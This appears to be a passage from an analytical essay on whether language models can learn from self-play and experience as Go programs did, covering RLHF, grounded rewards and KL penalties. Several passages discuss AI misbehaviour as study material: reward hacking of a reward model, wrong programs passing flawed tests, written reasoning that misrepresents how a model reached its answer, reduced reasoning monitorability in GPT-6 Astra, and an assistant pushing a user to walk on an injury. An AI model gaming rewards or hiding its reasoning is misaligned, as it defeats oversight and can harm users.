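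*Absolute Zero* (2025) removes the human problems instead. One model both invents programming problems and solves them, and running the code provides the correct answers. The model earns a reward for inventing problems it can solve only some of the time, which again resembles PFSP's preference for evenly matched opponents. The "zero" refers to this stage of training, because the model had already learned to program from human code. *SPIRAL* (2025) is a more direct counterpart to AlphaGo Zero. Its models played simple two-player zero-sum games, including tic-tac-toe and a small form of poker, against copies of themselves, and the researchers reported that the models also improved at mathematics.

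Such loops can stall because, under R1-Zero's training rule, a problem that the model always solves or never solves provides no signal. The loop keeps working only while the model can invent problems between these extremes. In Go, self-play always provides a suitable challenge because a copy of the player is an evenly matched opponent. A model that writes its own problems may keep producing variations on the ones it knows. AlphaProof needed a million human problems to avoid this, and the benefit of its test-time RL depended on the quality and number of the problem variants.

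Chess allows a direct comparison with the game programs. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) trained general language models to choose chess moves by RL. Rewards based on a chess network's evaluation of each move often worked better than a reward only for the best move, but all the models levelled off far below expert strength. The study suggests that they had not learned enough about chess in pretraining for RL to build on. It also includes an example from training with sparse rewards in which a Llama model's reasoning became a stream of unrelated words, such as "bishop tried surfing g4 d8". One example can't show how common this was, but the failure is a more extreme form of the readability problem in R1-Zero.

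Other studies train the model on more chess before RL. *ChessArena* (2025) uses supervised fine-tuning first on discussions of chess, then on selected games between language models, and finishes with RL using GRPO. Like AlphaGo, it puts imitation before RL, but it replaces most of the human games with model-generated ones.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* compares different kinds of demonstration for a model with 7 billion parameters. SFT on the best move in each position led to the strongest play after RL, but the model's written reasoning often disagreed with its move. SFT on sequences of several moves led to comparable strength, more stable RL and reasoning that matched the move. Rewarding good moves apparently did not correct the mismatch, so the demonstrations had a lasting effect on the model's reasoning. Measurements taken after SFT, including playing strength and how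 often the model made up facts about the board, helped predict its strength after RL. In Minecraft, by contrast, the smallest imitator played best at first, but larger ones overtook it after fine-tuning. *DipLLM* had already shown in Diplomacy that estimates of each order's value can make demonstrations more informative.

### New mathematics in 2026

By late 2026, language models were producing new mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten results that solve or make substantial progress on long-standing problems. It followed a disproof in May of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the ten results came from GPT-6 Astra and covered subjects from group theory to lattice cryptography, and Anthropic and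 Google have also reported advances.

AlphaGo's move 37 is the closest counterpart in the games, since AlphaGo also started by imitating people. The new results make it hard to argue that learning from human text confines a model to what people already know. They do not settle the dispute over pass@k, which would require giving Astra's base model the same problems and the same number of attempts. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the ten solutions cost about $2,000, in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That suggests the model did not need an enormous number of attempts, although the figure may leave out problems it failed to solve.

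Astra's results also can't be credited to RL alone. The published scores for R1-Zero separate the effect of RL from the base model's ability, and those for AlphaProof separate it from the effect of supervised fine-tuning. There are no similar figures for Astra, so its new mathematics could be due as much to better pretraining, better demonstrations or more computation per problem as to RL.

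## Which lessons from games carry over to language models

Some researchers expect language models to develop as Go programs did, where AlphaGo first learned from human games and self-play then made its successors far stronger than people. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, is the best-known case for this view.

### The argument from experience

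Silver and Sutton divide recent AI research into three periods. In the "era of simulation", RL programs mastered games such as Go and StarCraft II. In the "era of human data", language models learned a much wider range of tasks by imitating people, but researchers gave up the self-discovery that had made AlphaZero strong. They predict an "era of experience" that combines this wider range of tasks with self-discovery, with agents learning mostly from the results of their own actions.

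"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) predicts that human data will run short, because developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the sources good enough to improve a strong model. Existing data also can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has thought of yet. The data an agent generates from its own experience improves as the agent does, much as AlphaGo Zero's games became better training data as its play improved.

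Silver and Sutton also want to use "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after someone acts on a model's answer. Developers often have people judge the answer beforehand, so the model can't discover a strategy that the judges fail to appreciate. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was good, whereas an expert reading the recipe has to guess. A fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

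"Welcome to the Era of Experience" uses AlphaProof as its main example, and says the system started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. This description omits AlphaProof's pretraining on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. The example therefore supports the claim that experience can come to dominate training, but not the stronger claim that a system could do without human data.

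Silver and Sutton mostly make the weaker claim, but Silver's new company is betting on the stronger one. After leaving DeepMind, he launched Ineffable Intelligence in London, which raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, calls this Europe's largest seed investment ever. Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided "an amazing shortcut", according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. The company plans to train agents in simulated environments. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, write that its "superlearner" will use no pretraining and no imitation. They are partners at Sequoia, which co-led the investment, and their account describes the company's ambition without giving independent evidence that the plan will work.

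### Objections about the reward

Language models often learn from a much less reliable reward than winning at Go. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" in August 2024.

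Karpathy's post *RLHF is just barely RL* imagines training AlphaGo with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People would compare pairs of Go positions and choose the one they preferred. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a network would learn to imitate their preferences, and AlphaGo would train to reach positions that this network scored highly. People could misjudge who was winning, and AlphaGo could find strange positions that the network overrated. Karpathy added that RLHF can't run for long before the model learns to game the reward, and that nobody had convincingly demonstrated RL with a real objective at scale in an open domain.

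Silver and Sutton agree with much of this, since they also think human judgement imposes a ceiling. They propose replacing the reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had already shown that this can work when a program can check the answers, but its success doesn't answer Karpathy's question about how to give an objective reward for summarising an article.

Karpathy later became pessimistic about RL for language models more generally, as The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning* reports. In 2025 he objected that the outcome of a long attempt carries very little information about which steps were good. Information theory puts a limit on it. If a model succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

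$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At R1-Zero's initial success rate of 15.6%, that is 0.62 bits for a whole solution, which may run to thousands of tokens. In a demonstration, a single token to which the model gave a probability of one half provides a full bit.

Judging by the game-playing systems, learning only from final results makes RL inefficient but doesn't stop it from working. AlphaGo's RL stage used the results of 1.28 million games, at most one bit each, and produced a policy that beat the imitation-trained one in more than 80% of games. AlphaGo Zero reduced the problem by using search to provide a training target for every move. Silver and Sutton want to bring back value functions, which estimate future rewards, so that an agent can learn from changes in its expected reward before the final result arrives. For language models, that depends on accurately estimating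 how likely a half-finished answer is to succeed.

A further objection is that RL contributes only a small part of what a language model learns. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* recalls a 2016 comparison by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which learning to predict data is the bulk of a cake, supervised learning is the icing and RL is the cherry. RLHF Book adds that RL may already take more than a cherry's share of the computing budgets for agents. AlphaProof likewise used far more computation for RL than for supervised fine-tuning. But a large RL budget doesn't make the other stages of training unnecessary, since RL may depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

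An agent can also learn the wrong thing from grounded rewards. A fitness assistant rewarded for step count might encourage a user to walk on an injured ankle. Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that combines several measurements and adapts to the user's feedback, so that people can correct such mistakes gradually. The blogger barisdeniz (2026), in *Experience Is More Than Reward*, supports learning from experience but doubts that an adaptable reward ensures that an agent learns what people intended. Silver and Sutton concede that their method can't guarantee this. Their method also brings back human judgement, though people would now judge results instead of proposals, and they could correct only the harm they notice.

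### When checking is easier than generating

Karpathy's criticism makes it surprising that RLHF helps at all. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* partly explains why it does: people can easily judge many things they couldn't write an exact reward for. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why a reward model trained on such judgements should be more useful than the judgements themselves.

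Developers can train a language model on a set of human comparisons in two ways. An offline method adjusts the language model directly, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. An online method first trains a reward model on the pairs, then has the language model write new answers for the reward model to score. These scores add no information about what people like, because the reward model learned from the same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods end at the same policy if optimisation is perfect, there is no reference policy, and the reward models and policies can represent the same set of preferences.

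In practice, online training did better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise posts, using the same data, starting model and optimisation method for both approaches. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the final summaries and picked those from online training more often. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers varied the amount of preference data.

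They explain this by a "generation-verification gap". In a maze, a judge only has to recognise a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to pick the right turn in every cell. If the judge's task is simpler, it takes fewer examples to learn. RL then searches only among policies that do well by that simple standard, whereas offline training has to search among all possible policies.

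Swamy and colleagues found that nearly tripling the number of posts used in online training barely helped, so the benefit didn't seem to come just from more samples. Reward models much smaller than the language model were about as good as larger ones at picking the best of several summaries, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

They also predicted that the advantage would disappear if checking became as hard as generating. It did so in two tests:

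- When the model wrote summaries of only two words, online training improved its win rate by about one percentage point at most. There is little planning in two words, so choosing them is hardly more complex than judging them.
- When the reward measured the overlap with a particular human summary, online training gave no improvement. A judge would have to know that summary, and a model that knew it could simply write it out.

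These tests support the explanation, but they also changed other things, including who or what judged the summaries. All the experiments were on summarisation, so they don't show how large the gap is in conversation or programming.

This gap is very large in Go, where a short program can determine who won a finished game but playing well takes a large network and a search. The rules already determined everything AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play, which used computation to turn a simple test of winning into a strong policy. RLHF can do something similar, but its test comes from human comparisons and includes their mistakes. Swamy and colleagues' result therefore supports adding RL to human data but doesn't suggest that human data will become unnecessary.

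### The KL penalty in preference training

Many developers limit how far RL can move a language model by using a KL penalty, as Bakhtin and colleagues did in Diplomacy. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). Under the usual assumption, the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to y₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(y_2) - r(y_1)}}$$

which is the Elo formula on another scale. RL then looks for the policy π that maximises

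$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The reference π_ref is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy follows piKL's rule, with π_ref replacing the human policy, the reward model's score replacing the move's value, and β replacing λ.

Suppose the reference model writes a certain unusual answer once for every million times it writes an ordinary one. The reward model scores the unusual answer 3 points higher, which corresponds to a predicted 95% chance that people prefer it. At β = 0.5, the penalty holds the unusual answer to about one for every 2,500 ordinary answers. At β = 0.1, the unusual answer becomes about ten million times as likely as the ordinary one. The two are equally likely near β = 0.22.

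Relaxing the penalty makes the model favor the unusual answer whether it is a brilliant solution or nonsense that happens to score well. In the second case, the model will produce nonsense almost every time, which is the gaming that Karpathy described. This risk is greatest for unusual answers because the reward model was trained on few like them, so its scores are least reliable there.

Diplomacy's rules give an exact final score, so the penalty mainly keeps an agent's play compatible with that of people. In RLHF, the penalty also keeps the model close to answers that the reward model can judge. An exact reward removes that second purpose, which makes R1-Zero's very weak penalty reasonable for mathematics, though it also let the model's reasoning become hard to read.

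The KL penalty doesn't explain all the benefit of online training. Swamy and colleagues cite studies in which adding a penalty to offline training failed to close the gap with online methods. Their own experiments also found a gap, even when both approaches used the same type of penalty.

Silver and Sutton see some advantage in moving away from human reasoning. They think human language is very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for thought, and expect agents to discover better ones. They also acknowledge that such agents may be harder to interpret, which matters for safety because developers can look for signs of mistakes or deception in a model's written reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that such problems had become harder to detect from its reasoning. The drop alone isn't evidence that a weaker KL penalty or more RL caused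 it. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, and the finding may not apply to the newer model.

A strong penalty wouldn't guarantee honest reasoning either. It favors text that resembles the reference model's, and a fluent explanation can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. In the chess study described earlier, a model's written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose.

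### How closely four tasks resemble Go

Go has several features that helped self-play succeed. The table compares it with four tasks for language models.

| | Go | Formal proof | Code with tests | Essay writing | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | Yes | Yes, for the formal statement | Only for what the tests cover | No | No |
| Cheap resets | Yes | Yes | Yes, outside live systems | For drafts, but not for readers | No |
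| Opponent that grows harder | A copy of the player | Someone must supply harder problems | Someone must supply harder problems | Only if the judge improves too | Only with simulated people |
| Bounded actions | About 250 moves | Free text, with invalid steps rejected | Free text, with many errors caught | Free text | Free text |
| Works without human conventions | Yes | Until people need to read the proof | Until people need to maintain the code | No | No |

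Small flaws in a reward matter most on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a programming problem correctly in one attempt out of 1,000, and the tests mistakenly accept 1% of wrong programs. In 100,000 attempts, the tests will accept 100 correct programs and about 1,000 wrong ones, so about 91% of the rewarded programs will be wrong. RL would then mostly teach the model to write wrong programs that pass the tests. Lean rejects every invalid proof, so AlphaProof could safely learn from very rare successes.

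Resets let a program try different actions in the same situation. R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each question, but a fitness assistant can't test 16 different pieces of advice on one person from the same starting point. Experience with people also accumulates slowly. If each trial lasted three months, matching the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's first run would take 10,000 users more than 120 years, although a million users could do it in about 15 months. Silver and Sutton suggest that agents learn world models, which predict the consequences of actions, and use them to plan. That would save time only where the predictions were accurate.

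In Go, self-play gives a system an evenly matched opponent. In proof and programming, a model can get a similar challenge by inventing problems near the limit of its ability. This is harder to arrange for essay writing. Two versions of a model could compete to write the better essay, but they would learn the tastes of whatever fixed judge picked the winner, including its mistakes. In Go, the rules decide who wins, so a stronger opponent exposes real weaknesses.

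Whether an untrained policy ever earns a reward probably matters more than the number of possible actions. If success requires one particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a policy that picks tokens at random will produce it on average once in 10^25 attempts. The same vocabulary allows 10^5,000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens, compared with roughly 10^360 possible games of Go, but DORA learned to play Diplomacy without human games despite that game's huge number of moves.

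### Three predictions about human data

The games suggest three possible futures for human data in language-model training. Researchers could distinguish between them by training the same network on different amounts of human text, continuing RL until each version stops improving, and testing each version with both an automatic checker and people.

If language models follow Go, versions trained with different amounts of human data will eventually reach similar strength, or those with less will become stronger. If they follow StarCraft II, versions with too little human data will hardly improve, because they seldom do anything worth rewarding, but above some minimum, extra human data will make little difference to final strength. If they follow Diplomacy, the versions may score equally well with the checker, but those with less human data will do worse with people, and further training with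 copies of themselves won't fix this.

The prediction from Go is most likely to hold in formal proof, where the reward is exact and the checker accepts any valid proof, whether or not it looks human. R1-Zero's results in mathematics also suggest that demonstrations can become unnecessary. But R1-Zero and the formal-proof system both started from pretrained models, so neither shows that pretraining is unnecessary. A superlearner trained as Huang and Lin describe would test the stronger claim, if its simulated environments didn't already contain much of the human knowledge it was supposed to discover.

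The StarCraft prediction currently fits most of the evidence from mathematics and programming. R1-Zero could improve because its base model already solved some problems. RL failed without an initial SFT stage in Chu and colleagues' experiments, and it levelled off early in chess. Human data may not always be necessary, since a sequence of simple environments might lead an untrained network to its first rewards. But human data also supplies the problems, and an agent that invented its own might become excellent at mathematics that people have no interest in.

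Conversation and essay writing fit the Diplomacy prediction best, because an answer succeeds only if people understand it and find it useful. R1-Zero followed instructions much less reliably than the finished R1, which had trained on demonstrations and on rewards for helpfulness. Progress in 2026 has also been uneven. In November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, but judged AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. The judgment about writing is one blogger's opinion, and the difference could have other causes, but we would expect such a difference if RL helps most where a program can check the result.

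Even the Diplomacy prediction doesn't require an archive of human examples. DORA failed to learn people's conventions because it played only with copies of itself, and it might have learned them from enough games with people. Silver and Sutton count human users as part of an agent's environment. An assistant could therefore learn from its users what it would otherwise learn from an archive, but if it started without any human language, it would need a great many users willing to teach it.

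More than one prediction can apply to a single task. According to thezvi, the Riemann proof was originally 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Lean can verify a proof of either length, but mathematicians need one they can read to understand why the hypothesis is true.
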